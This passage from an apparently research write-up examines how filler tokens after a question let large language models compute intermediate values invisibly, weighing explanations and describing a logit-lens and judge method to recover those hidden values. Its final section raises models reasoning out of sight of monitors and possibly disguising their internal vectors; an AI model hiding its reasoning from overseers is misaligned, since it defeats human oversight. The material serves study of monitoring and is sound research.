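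The experiments do not show which of these matters most, but they show that how parallel a task looks does not predict the size of the gain. Two-fact addition has two independent lookups, which makes it the most obviously parallel of the four tasks, yet DeepSeek V3 gained ten times as much on the equations. This may be because, when the model failed on two-fact addition, it had usually found both facts and made its mistake in a later step, so extra room for lookups would not have helped.

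A better test of the depth limit would keep the filler the same and make the chain longer. If filler adds only width, its benefit should disappear once the chain is too long for the model's layers. Brauer and colleagues' equation problems all have chains of the same length, so they can't be used to test this. Longer chains would also be an imperfect test, because a model can merge the equations, as it can merge shuffles. In the example, the two equations combine into 4 · bec − 71, which gives 129 in one step.

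*Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) fine-tuned models to trace paths through a graph, with dots after the question. The models managed only a few steps when trained on the final answer alone, and several times as many when each step had its own training target.

### Rival explanations for the gains

A pretrained model could benefit from filler for at least three reasons, and they are not mutually exclusive.

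| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| More width: the model does part of the calculation at the filler positions | Intermediate values appear there, and transplanting them affects the answer | Some gains remain when the filler has no access to the question |
| A second reading: filler positions can attend to the whole question, unlike most of the question's own tokens | Filler helps after the question but not before it | The same gains remain |
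| Attention or position effects: the filler changes how the model answers, whatever the filler positions contain | Some gains remain when the filler has no access to the question | Transplants show that the content of the filler also matters |

Attention patterns in DeepSeek V3 fit the second explanation. Without filler, the answer position's attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, this falls to between 3% and 4%, and the filler receives 13% to 18%, depending on the filler's length. The filler positions attend to the question and to one another, so information from the question reaches the answer largely through the filler.

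The placement of the filler also matters in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. Opus 4.5 scored 71.8% on multiplication without filler, 80.7% when repetitions of the word "pause" came after the question, and 73.4% when they came before it. Lengthening the prompt is therefore not enough to produce the larger gain. But filler after the question also increases the distance between the question and the answer, so this test does not rule out every effect of position.

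The evidence for the third explanation comes from tests of Qwen3-235B on multiplication. The researchers blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, so the vectors at the filler positions could not contain information about the numbers to be multiplied.

| Setting | No filler | Filler | Filler with no access to earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, no solved examples | 57.3% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
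| Counting, no solved examples, separate test | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| Random numbers, ten solved examples | 64.3% | 66.4% | 68.4% |

Each gain is only a few points, and some could be due to chance. But blocking the filler's access to the question did not remove the gain in any of the three settings. Without that access, the model could not have done any of the multiplication at the filler positions, which suggests that the gains come from effects on attention or position.

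The kind of filler can also matter. Random numbers lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication when the prompt had no solved examples but raised it when there were ten. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication when the researchers ran it on their own hardware, but using a list of animal names as filler reduced this to almost zero because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. Filler can therefore change how a model behaves as well as how much it can compute.

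Animal names also helped Qwen3-235B more than Fibonacci numbers did when the task was to count the variables in a piece of code. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from the model's vectors. At layer 75, the classifier was right 70% of the time with animal names, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% without filler. The more helpful filler held more information about the answer, as one would expect if the model did useful work there, but a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

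The blocking experiments involve a model that benefits from filler only in some settings, and the gains they explain are small. Brauer and colleagues do not report a similar test on DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2, so it is unclear how much of those models' larger gains depends on what the filler contains. Replacing the vector at each filler position with its average over many questions would test this, because it would remove everything specific to the question but leave the number of positions unchanged. If DeepSeek V3 still solved 61% of the equations, extra width could not explain its improvement.

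### Reading the hidden values

Pfau and colleagues point out that any text that takes little computation to produce could serve as filler, including a repetition of the question. The results on large models show that the concern about hidden reasoning applies at least to short calculations. Kimi K2.5 can write 25 dots and then give an answer it would otherwise have missed, and the text contains none of the intermediate values.

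An inspector with access to the model's vectors can often recover those values. Brauer and colleagues developed a method that requires neither labelled examples nor further training:

1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers.
2. Subtract each token's average score across all examples, which removes tokens that always rank highly.
3. Add up the remaining scores over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
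4. Give this list, without the question or the answer, to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about.

| Task | Model | Hidden values among the top two tokens | Recovered with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition (both numbers) | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition (both numbers) | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
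| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Equations (the middle variable) | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

These figures cover only problems the models answered correctly. When the judge received the list from a different problem, it almost never named the right values, so it was not just guessing from the type of task.

But the judge can also recover numbers that aren't in the list. In two-fact addition, the list often includes the names of the chemical elements. When the researchers replaced the two correct numbers with random ones and left the names, the judge still recovered both correct numbers for DeepSeek V3 in 39.2% of cases. It probably worked them out from the names, which already appear in the question. The scores without a judge are therefore better evidence of what the model computed. The equations offer no such clues,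 and the judge made almost no difference on them.

Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to tasks like these, in which the hidden value is a number or a name and the model has no reason to conceal it. The logit lens can only detect information that resembles the model's vocabulary, and a goal or an intention to deceive may not correspond to any single token. It also cannot detect computation in the attention patterns. The experiments do not test whether a model could learn to hide its calculation by making its vectors look like those of harmless text. The method requires access to the model's internal vectors, so outside researchers cannot apply it to closed models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT.
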